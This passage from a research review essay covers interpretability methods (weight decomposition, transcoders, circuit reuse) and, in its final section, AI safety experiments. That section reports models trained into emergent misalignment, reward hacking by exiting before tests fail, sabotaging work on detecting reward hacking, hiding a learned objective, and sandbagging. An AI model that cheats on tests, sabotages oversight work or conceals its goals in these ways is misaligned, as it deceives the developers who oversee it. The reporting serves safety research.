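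The best earlier figure Bushnaq and colleagues knew of was the 10% for GPT-4. VPD's results are similar or better, even though it replaced 24 matrices and the GPT-4 work replaced the activity at only one layer. This is progress, but the percentages aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-4 is a far larger model and the two models may have had very different amounts of training for their size.

The adversarial test gave weaker results. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the divergence between the two models' predictions, which is 0 if they agree and would be below 11 for a model that gave every token the same probability. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces ruin the model's predictions.

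Bushnaq and his co-authors don't think a decomposition should pass this test perfectly. In a model with superposition, every inactive computation adds a little noise, most of which normally cancels out. An adversary can make the total large by keeping the pieces whose noise is positive and removing those whose noise is negative. So when researchers evaluate a decomposition, VPD's adversary has to use one setting for a whole batch of text. Gross and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to prove a minimum accuracy for small networks. It is still unclear how much robustness is enough. The question matters because explanations of separate inputs can be combined into an account of the whole model only if the pieces needed for one input don't disturb the model's computation on the others.

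An example with brackets shows how an explanation grows as the test gets stricter. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. A graph of 14 subcomponents predicts this correctly when everything else is off, and removing two of them from the full model lowers the probability to 0.046. But the 14 fail completely when an adversary can switch other subcomponents back on. For the similar prediction just after "u", the graph that allows for an adversary has 162 subcomponents.

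### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders on the same model. With each method's usual training objective, VPD gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. This setup favoured VPD, because its objective concerned the model's final output while the transcoders learned to reproduce each layer separately. When the transcoders also trained on the final output, the best of them beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for. VPD was more stable, with its loss rising by between 0.32 and 0.42 whichever activity the blocks received.

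VPD also showed little sign of feature splitting. When the researchers allowed eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a somewhat stricter count. The transcoders used nearly all of their available features. More than half of the features in a small transcoder dictionary had several close matches in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. This matters for compression because we can't infer how many parts a model has from a dictionary that grows whenever it is given more room.

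To compare how easy the parts are to interpret, the researchers gave a language model several texts that activate the same part and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD and ordinary transcoders scored about equally well once the researchers stopped counting subcomponents of very low importance as active.

Transcoders were more consistent than VPD across repeated runs. The researchers matched each part found in one run with the most similar part from another run with a different seed. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the average similarity was 0.81 for transcoders trained layer by layer. For VPD, it was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions instead of one true set of mechanisms.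 That would be consistent with the XOR network, which fitted two different algorithms.

### Changing a model by hand

Lillicrap and Kording's test would require writing a language model by hand, which nobody can yet do, but Bushnaq and colleagues edited a small part of one. Six subcomponents in the model's third layer were active mostly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". The researchers replaced the direction that one of these subcomponents writes with the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o", but mostly treated colons in other contexts as before.

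They compared the edit with ordinary fine-tuning of a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. With ten examples, it did better than the manual edit on nearby text but worse on text in general. The researchers describe the task as cherry-picked, because the model happened to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons. The edit shows that they understood this piece's function well enough to change it, but retraining would often be better for people who only want a different behaviour.

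*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes a more demanding edit in a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million weights outside the token table. Its method decomposes only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and leaves the rest in one large remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey chose two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents. They picked two pairs of these that seemed specific to one line or the other and swapped the directions the subcomponents write. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed.

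This is good evidence that the pieces reflect the model's own mechanism, because the method's objective didn't reward pieces that people can rewire, and the researchers tried no other pairs. But a short memorised phrase is easy to edit, and they expect editing knowledge about the world to be harder. A model may also do the same thing in several redundant ways, and the decomposition might then find only some of them.

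They also used the method to extract everything the four-layer model needs for CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model built from these alone behaved much like the original on CSS but broke down on every other language they tested. On English, it tended to repeat "the". Understanding a single ability may therefore require a much shorter description than understanding the whole model.

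### Which description should be short

Like sparse autoencoders, VPD gives a shorter description for each input. The 205 subcomponents needed at an average token contain between 300,000 and 800,000 numbers, depending on which matrices they come from. That is about 1% to 3% of the 28 million weights in those matrices.

The decomposition doesn't shorten the description of the whole network. The 9,972 subcomponents in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the original matrices. A separate network estimates which subcomponents are needed, and its layer sizes imply about 540 million weights, 19 times as many as it helps to explain. The model runs without that network, but a researcher needs either it or a long series of ablations to find the subcomponents relevant to a new piece of text. This is consistent with Lillicrap and Kording's claim that the weights as a whole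 have no short description.

It does bear on their claim that there is no description people can read and use. An automated system gave each of the 10,000 most active subcomponents a label of about eight words. Together the labels would run to about 80,000 words, the length of an ordinary book, which a person could read in a few days. They would mostly describe when each subcomponent is active, with little about how the subcomponents work together.

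Bushnaq and colleagues accept that they may be shortening the wrong description. Sparse autoencoders are used to find a short description of a model's activity, and VPD is used to find a short description of the weights that matter on each input. But researchers want to understand the computation, meaning how the weights and nonlinear operations turn an input into an output. A few simple weight matrices can still interact in complicated ways when their outputs feed into the same nonlinear unit. The number and rank of the subcomponents are therefore only proxies for how complicated the computation is, and Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure to replace them.

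They face the same choice when they group subcomponents that work together. Their formula for the cost of a grouping is

Σ sᵢ(log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group i is needed, and rᵢ is how many subcomponents it contains. The first term is the cost of naming the group to someone who already has the full list. The second stands for the cost of describing its weights to someone who is looking at a single input and has no list. The researchers choose α according to which reader they have in mind. Like Ayonrinde and colleagues, they leave out the cost of the list itself, on the grounds that it becomes negligible with enough data.

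The short account of one input may be enough to answer a question about the model's response to it. A guarantee about everything the model might do would require the whole list and the interactions between its entries. Bushnaq and colleagues have made a first attempt to measure these interactions at the nonlinear units. The interactions seem simpler than they could have been, which is encouraging, but the researchers consider the evidence far from definitive.

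## Features and circuits that are reused

A decomposed language model still has thousands of parts, each needing its own explanation. The account could be much shorter if a few parts produced most of the model's behaviour across many situations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe the worst case, in which a model handles each task differently. Working out a circuit for every task would then leave us no better off than with the full model. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace much of their field to a more hopeful hypothesis, that networks generalise because they use the same computation for many inputs.

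### What a repeated part saves

A description has to spell out a repeated part only once. If a part takes B bits and occurs n times, writing it out every time takes nB bits. Writing it once and pointing to it n times takes

B + nr

bits, where r is the length of each pointer, including whatever varies between uses.

Suppose a vision network has ten units that detect curves, each at a different angle. Each unit takes input from a 5 × 5 patch in each of 64 channels (the outputs of 64 units in the previous layer), so it has 5 × 5 × 64 = 1,600 weights, and the ten together have 16,000. If the units are exact rotated copies of one another, 1,600 weights and ten angles describe them all.

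If some units are inexact rotated copies of another, the compressed description must also store a correction for each copied weight. Suppose nine units are copies of a tenth, each unit has 1,600 weights, and each weight takes 8 bits. If the copies differ from the rotated original by about a sixteenth of the size of a typical weight, the corrections cover a range 16 times smaller, so each takes 4 bits instead of 8. There are 9 × 1,600 = 14,400 corrections.

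| Difference between copies | Bits for corrections | Total bits | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12,880 | 90% |
| A sixteenth of a typical weight | 57,600 | 70,480 | 45% |
| A quarter of a typical weight | 86,400 | 99,280 | 22% |
| No template used | – | 128,000 | 0% |

Reproducing the exact weights requires storing even small differences, which uses up much of the saving. Someone who only needs nearly the same behavior can leave out corrections that hardly affect the output.

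If a model uses the same attention head for two tasks, its file already contains that head only once, so discovering the overlap doesn't make the file smaller. It does shorten the explanation, because a reader who understands the head from one task doesn't have to start again with the other. Shared heads are therefore evidence about whether a readable description exists, while rotated copies are also evidence about how far the weights can shrink.

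### Repeated patterns in a vision network

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) repeatedly found the same arrangements of connections in different circuits of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They called these arrangements motifs, a term from systems biology. In one motif, the network handles two cases separately and then combines them. For example, it detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two pathways that inhibit each other, and later units respond to a head facing either way. Another motif is superposition. For instance, one layer has a unit for cars, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mostly detect dogs.

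The most important motif for compression is a family of units that are transformed copies of one another. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes rotated copies of curve, edge and line detectors, copies of colour detectors for different hues, and circle detectors of different sizes. The connections between families follow the same pattern. A curve detector is excited by earlier detectors of curves at similar angles and inhibited by detectors of curves at opposite angles, and these weights rotate with the unit. The paper compares this to finding the same function pasted in many places in a computer program.

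The vast majority of features in the early layers seem to belong to such families. Deeper in the network, rotated copies become less prominent and mirror-image pairs more common. A family of ten exact copies can save 90% of the bits, but a pair can save only half. Olah and colleagues also warn that some families have missing members and that some units are wired slightly differently from the rest. They chose especially clean examples for several illustrations and didn't measure the typical difference between copies, so it is unclear which row of the table applies to the whole network. The curve circuit also has many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

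InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in an image. Without this, it would need a separate curve detector for each position. Its objective, learning rule and architecture don't specify rotated copies of the curve detector, so the network has to learn them from photographs.

Olah's team also built rotation into the architecture of a network roughly based on InceptionV1, requiring half the units to have 16 rotated copies. As they had predicted, the trained network learned counterparts of several families in InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and the direction of fur. Its accuracy was very poor, but they hadn't tried to tune it. Still, the experiment suggests that engineers can sometimes move a pattern they find in trained weights into the architecture, where it takes very little space to describe. How much of a network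 the recipe explains therefore depends partly on what researchers have learned from the weights of earlier networks.

### Attention heads that serve two tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick looked for parts of GPT2-Medium, a language model with 384 attention heads, that two tasks share. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "Matthew and Robert had fun at school. Robert gave a ring to". In the other, it had to name the colour of one object from a list of three coloured objects.

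They used path patching to measure how one part of the model directly affects another. They ran the model on two nearly identical texts, one with "Robert gave" and one with "Matthew gave", then copied a head's output from one run into the other and let the change reach only selected later parts. They began with the heads that most affected the answer and worked backwards.

In the task with names, some attention heads detect that "Robert" appears twice. Inhibition heads then reduce later heads' attention to that name, and mover heads copy the remaining name, "Matthew", to the output. In the task with colours, the model again detects a repeated word, this time the object in the question. Content gatherer heads pass this information on, and mover heads copy the matching colour.

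Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 mattered for both. Four were specific to names and three to colours. Sets of 29 and 28 heads picked at random from 384 would share only about two.

Merullo and his co-authors tested their account by changing the model. Before the change, GPT2-Medium always answered the colour question with one of the three colours in the list, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colours. The researchers made three of these heads attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

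The researchers told the model which colours were wrong, which makes this gain less impressive. The negative mover head acts on the answer directly, and changing it alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads gave better evidence. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the effect passed through the mover heads, as expected from the circuit for names. The mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

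The overlap was much smaller for less similar tasks:

| Task | Compared with | Shared parts |
|---|---|---|
| Colours of objects | Names | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Capital cities | Names and colours | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Picking a later year | Colours | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Picking a later year | Names | 3 of 18 (17%) |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only attention heads and the others include feed-forward layers. But 78% is clearly not typical. Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because the model's strategy for it resembled the one for names, and they leave open how often the model reuses the circuit in other tasks.

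The name and colour tasks shared fewer heads in larger models. The ten most important heads for names and the ten most important for colours had five in common in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL. Several of the heads for names in GPT2-XL still acted as mover heads in the colour task, so one explanation could cover heads in both circuits, but a reader would still have more heads to identify.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse between symbolic and ordinary-language versions of a task, but notes that both versions end in a yes or no. The shared heads might therefore handle only the answer and not the reasoning before it. The same may be true of the mover heads, since four of the seven that GPT2-Medium uses to name capital cities also appear in the other two circuits. The 2026 paper also mentions work by Nainani and colleagues in which the circuit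 for names still worked on reworded prompts but gained some extra connections. It concludes that researchers should not assume that circuits will be reused in a new setting, or that they won't be.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) uses attribution graphs to study how a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes "the opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. The model uses many of the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, along with some features specific to each language. The paper reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high as in a smaller model. This is the opposite of the trend with size in GPT-2, perhaps because a feature can stay the same even if different heads carry it.

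The same work describes a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It is active both in sums such as 36 + 59 and when the model predicts the year of a journal volume from its number. Nobody designed these two uses to resemble each other, so the overlap is better evidence of general reuse than an overlap between two similar test tasks would be. But this is a single example, and the finding depends on how faithfully the replacement model represents the original.

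### Shared dynamics in recurrent networks

Some of the best evidence for reuse comes from neuroscience, whose researchers Lillicrap and Kording were trying to persuade. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks that neuroscientists commonly give to people and animals. In one task, the network sees a direction, remembers it through a delay and responds in the same direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction. A separate input specifies the task.

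Leaving out random noise, the activity h of the units changes according to

τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W h + W_in u + b)

Here u is the list of inputs, W holds the connections between units, W_in holds the connections from the inputs, b is a list of constants and σ is a nonlinear operation. If the inputs stay constant, the right-hand side may be zero at some patterns of activity, called fixed points. A network that reaches one exactly stays there. The networks developed a ring of fixed points to remember a direction, with a different place on the ring for each direction. After the stimulus disappears, the activity settles on the ring and stays near the place for that direction.

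Driscoll and her co-authors call such a structure a dynamical motif. To test whether two tasks share a motif, they changed the task input in small steps from one task's value to the other's and followed the fixed points. If a fixed point moved smoothly, they counted it as the same one in both tasks. If it jumped or changed between stable and unstable, they took this as a sign that the tasks use different motifs. They acknowledge that another route between the two inputs might still connect such tasks smoothly.

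By this test, several tasks that require remembering a direction use the same ring. Two tasks that require sorting directions into categories share a different set of fixed points. Switching off a group of units that supports one motif mainly impaired performance on the tasks that need that motif. For example, removing the group for delayed responses affected only tasks with a delay.

Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared motifs, which suggests that a lack of space doesn't explain the sharing. But three of the 15 tasks had parts that no other task seemed to use.

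The researchers also measured how much a network has to learn to add a new task. They trained a 256-unit network on other tasks, then froze all its weights and trained only the 256 connections from a new task input. That is about 1/280 of the roughly 72,000 weights in the whole network. A network that already had motifs for remembering a direction and for reversing one quickly learned to combine them. Networks without the reversal motif learned more slowly and less reliably, but some still learned the task by training only those 256 connections.

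Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the networks developed modular parts because the tasks are built from a few common steps. If so, the experiment shows that networks can exploit shared steps when tasks have them. It is much weaker evidence that networks reuse parts for recognising dogs and violins, which have little in common.

Two later papers use the same 15 tasks. In *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026), a network trained on them again developed a ring-like structure for remembering directions. The paper notes that its measure, which concerns how the network learns, can't establish reuse without a separate analysis of each task.

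*Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) explains why similar activity can be misleading. Suppose a simple linear network has two variables, x and y, and y starts at zero and stays there. The network's activity is then the same with or without a connection from y to x, but a disturbance to y changes x only if the connection exists. The paper therefore compares how a trained 256-unit network responds to disturbances in different tasks. It finds that the network develops pathways for memory tasks that carry a disturbance across the delay, while in tasks that need an immediate response, the effects of a disturbance stay more local.

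### The same parts in separately trained models

If different models learn the same features and circuits, researchers could carry an explanation from one model to the next, though the description of any single model wouldn't get shorter. Olah and colleagues call this recurrence "universality" and imagine a "periodic table of visual features". They found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1 and two other families of image classifiers, but described their evidence as anecdotal.

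Driscoll and her co-authors trained three networks for each of 48 combinations of settings, such as size and nonlinear operation. Much the same parts of the tasks grouped together in all of them, and the resemblance was weaker in untrained networks. A description of which computations go together therefore carries over from one network to another, although the exact arrangement of fixed points varied.

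In language models, the match between individual units is much weaker. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds, using their activity on 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of hidden units had counterparts in the other models that were consistently active on the same text. This may underestimate how much the models share, because a feature can be a direction spread over many units, and two models can spread the same feature differently.

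Sparse autoencoders should help with this problem, but they aren't very consistent themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares large dictionaries trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds. Only about 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 were shared across seeds. The model was identical each time, so the other 70% reflect differences between the dictionaries. So when dictionaries from two different models fail to match, we can't assume that the models have different features.

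### Narrow rules and rare skills

Other evidence suggests that language models rely on many narrow rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues looked for the hidden units that language models use to do arithmetic. Many of these units followed simple heuristics, such as responding when a number falls within a certain range, and their combined effect explained most of the models' accuracy. The researchers found no general procedure for addition or subtraction.

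Suppose the question is 226 − 68. One unit might raise the score of every answer from 150 to 159, and another the score of every answer ending in 8. Only 158 gets both increases. Covering all the answers from 0 to 999 this way takes 100 ranges and ten final digits, or 110 rules instead of 1,000. So heuristics can save space if they combine with one another, and Anthropic's feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 could be part of such a collection. The collection would still be much longer than the usual method of adding digits and carrying.

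Feature splitting makes it harder to know how often models reuse a part. If a larger dictionary splits a feature active on 1% of tokens into ten features active on 0.1% each, the description has ten rarely used parts instead of one common part, though the model hasn't changed. The pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found in the weights showed little splitting, so they may be better for measuring reuse.

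*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect a long list of parts however researchers divide a model. It proposes that a language model learns discrete skills, called quanta, roughly in order of how often they are useful. The share of tokens that need the skill ranked k is proportional to

k^(−(1+α))

where α is a positive constant. If a model has learned the n most useful skills, the loss that remains above the floor comes from all the others and is proportional to n^(−α). If each skill also takes a certain number of examples to learn, then n grows with the amount of data D as D^(1/(1+α)), and the avoidable loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

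The exponent of 0.141 that Cagnetta and colleagues derived for WikiText would imply an α of about 0.16, so halving the avoidable loss would take about 70 times as many skills. This closely resembles the heavy tail of rare patterns that Lillicrap and Kording described in Go. If the model is right, an explanation that covers only the common skills will leave out a substantial part of what a language model can do.

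The evidence for discrete skills in language is fairly weak. The paper's clearest demonstration uses an artificial set of tasks whose frequencies follow a power law by design. Cagnetta and his co-authors derive their exponents without assuming discrete skills, so a smooth scaling law doesn't favour the quanta account. The paper also assumes, for simplicity, that every skill takes up the same amount of network capacity, which leaves out the possibility that later skills need less because they reuse parts of earlier ones.

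The length of the tail also doesn't determine how compressible it is. The rare patterns in Go all follow from a few rules, while the birthdays of unrelated people have no common source. A rare skill in a language model could be a new combination of familiar parts, like the task that Driscoll's networks learned with 256 numbers, or it could need parts of its own. Merullo and colleagues' comparison doesn't show which is more common, because they chose their main pair of tasks for its similarity. A better test would pick rare skills at random and measure how much each adds to a description of the skills already explained.

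None of these studies calculates how many bits the reuse it found would save across a whole model. That would require adding up the bits for the shared parts, the pointers to them and the corrections for every layer, as in the curve detector example. The closest result for language models is Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition, but its pieces contain about as many numbers as the weights they replace. Reuse has made parts of networks easier to explain, but nobody has yet shown that it makes a whole language model much shorter to describe.

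## Safety experiments in which the recipe is known

Long descriptions of a model's features and circuits would matter less for safety if people could predict its behavior from how it was trained. Safety researchers can test this because they often train the models they study, so they know the objective, learning rule, architecture and data. Several of their best-known results surprised even people who knew all of this.

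### Insecure code and harmful advice

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a programming request with code that had a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20% of its answers were harmful, while the original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the intentions or interests of the people it is supposed to serve.

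They also trained a model on the same flawed code but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. This model stayed well behaved. Both runs used the same objective, learning rule, architecture and assistant's code, so the difference in behavior came from a few words in the users' requests.

Betley's team discovered the effect by accident, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. They rated the real results as highly surprising. This is weaker evidence than recorded probabilities, but it suggests that experts who knew how the model was trained would mostly have failed to predict its behaviour.

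In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing that training. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores for its answers, and gave wrong answers higher scores.

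### A villain among the features

Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and tested whether adding each one's direction to the original model's activity made its answers harmful. Ten features had a strong effect. The strongest, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on text such as the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

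They suggest that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. Gradient descent makes a villain more prominent because that raises the probability of bad car advice, and the villain's other habits become more prominent too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for the source of such features in a million web documents from an open collection of training text, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant directions before anyone had trained a misaligned version of the model, which supports the idea that fine-tuning strengthens something already there.

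The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, ordinary tests detected misalignment only once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature was already noticeably more active at 5%. However, they had chosen this feature because they knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, and a developer looking for an unknown problem wouldn't have that advantage.

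Li and colleagues dispute the explanation in terms of characters. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the model's activity before fine-tuning. Prompts closer to the data got more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They grouped the prompts in sets of up to 20, averaged each set's scores and reported the result for the best layer, so the relation is probably weaker for single prompts. When they prompted a model to act like an evil character, without fine-tuning it, its harmful answers showed no such trend with distance.

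Examples written as advice also caused much more misalignment than examples with the same content written as code. Switching to the less harmful format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. The direction associated with misalignment was nearly the same after training on medical and on financial advice, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. An explanation found in one model therefore may not apply to another, even if both are misaligned and were fine-tuned with the same method.

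### Forecasting misbehaviour from the data

Now that people know about emergent misalignment, they might be able to anticipate it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of over 5,000 questions to test such predictions. Each question describes a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of failure, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and asks whether fine-tuning will make that failure significantly more common. The researchers had already trained the models, so they knew the answers.

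A forecaster's score is the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged than to a randomly chosen case in which it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Seventeen leading language models, each shown 100 training examples and a description of the model, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to predict their own behaviour after training scored 0.448.

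The researchers' own system reached 0.801. It combines four numbers in a simple statistical formula:

- how often this type of failure emerged in earlier training runs
- how consistently the dataset encourages it, in the judgement of a language model that searches the data
- how strongly the dataset encourages misbehaviour of any kind
- how often the model already failed in this way before fine-tuning

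The system made forecasts for five models more capable than any it had learned from, as well as for unfamiliar datasets, so it had found regularities that carry over to new cases. This is good evidence that training can explain behaviour. But on a test set where the failure emerged in half the cases, the system was right only 69.7% of the time. Chen and colleagues also measured failures with multiple-choice questions and trained on only 1,000 examples at a time, which is much simpler than developing a commercial model.

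The dataset had by far the largest effect of the things that varied between their runs. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rule instead in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and found none under which the model learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They also trained on chemistry answers people had posted on a public website. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but even those with the most upvotes caused some, so a developer who removes only the obviously bad examples might still get a misaligned model.

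### A preference passed on through numbers

Later in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that one language model can pass a preference to another through data in which no reader could have noticed it. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's animal much more often than it had before fine-tuning. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

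It happened mainly when the teacher and student came from the same original model. A short calculation shows why shared starting weights could matter. Suppose both models start from the same weights and training moves the teacher's by a small amount Δ. On any input, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. If the student takes a step of gradient descent to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two movements is

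Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves towards it, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the argument no longer applies.

Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a single small training step. They also trained small digit classifiers to imitate a teacher's outputs that had nothing to do with digits, and these students learned to recognise digits only if they shared the teacher's starting weights. Starting weights are part of the full training specification but not of the recipe, so two students with the same architecture, objective, learning rule and data can turn out differently. The proof only partly explains the animal experiment, because the teacher there got its preference from a prompt, not from a change in its weights.

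Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that other details matter just as much. LoRA is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It leaves each weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the size of the change. Nief and his co-authors tried to pass on a preference for wolves to Qwen2.5-7B, varying the rank and the system prompt, a short instruction placed before each conversation. Before training, 8.9% of the model's answers mentioned a wolf.

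| Rank | Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Answers mentioning a wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | "You are Qwen…" | Same | 20.8% |
| 32 | "You are Qwen…" | Same | 50.4% |
| 32 | "You are Qwen…" | None | 12.9% |
| 512 | "You are Qwen…" | Same | 10.3% |
| 16 | "You are Claude…" | Same | 75.8% |

Training all the weights without LoRA removed the effect. The random seed used to generate the numbers also made a large difference, much larger than the training seed did. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" strengthened a preference for wolves, which few people would guess. Few would even think to record some of these details when describing how they trained a model.

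The researchers switched the student's LoRA weights on only while it processed the word "Qwen" in its system prompt, and most of the effect remained. When they switched the weights on everywhere except at that word, most of the effect disappeared. This explains why changing the prompt mattered so much. But their title claims more than they established, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

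### Cheating on programming tasks

Deliberately flawed datasets are artificial, so researchers at Anthropic looked for a similar effect in more realistic training. In November 2025 they reported giving a model documents that described tricks for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in reinforcement learning without doing the intended task, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. They then trained the model on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

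The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that its training hadn't rewarded. Given a programming project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation but not on longer tasks, so a tester who only chatted with it would have missed the problem.

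When the model was told during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it cheated just as much but was far less likely to misbehave elsewhere. Requesting insecure code for a security class had a similar effect in Betley's experiment. In both cases the model learned the same narrow behaviour, but what it learned more broadly depended on whether the prompt made that behaviour legitimate.

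OpenAI's results were milder. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, it became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight, but it showed 0% misalignment on their main test. The two companies used different models, training and tests, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. A general description such as "reinforcement learning on programming tasks, with some cheating" fits both experiments, so it doesn't predict which result a developer will get.

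### Searching for a hidden objective

In all these experiments, researchers knew what behaviour to measure. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set a harder test by asking teams to find a model's hidden objective. They had trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers in reinforcement learning. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws described only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

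Four teams investigated the model. Three could examine its weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the replies. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the first three teams found the objective and the fourth did not. The successful teams used prompting, searches of the training data and features from a sparse autoencoder.

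Finding the answer in the training data is evidence that the full training specification is useful. The teams couldn't have learned about chocolate from the objective, learning rule and architecture alone. Finding the answer through features is evidence that studying internals is useful too. This game can't show which of the two matters more, because the three teams with access to the weights also had the data. The data were also unusually helpful, since they described the flaws in plain English. If an objective arose by accident, the training data probably wouldn't contain such documents.

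The results of a later blind game at the UK AI Security Institute were more discouraging. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five once they could also train the models (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

### Internals against behaviour

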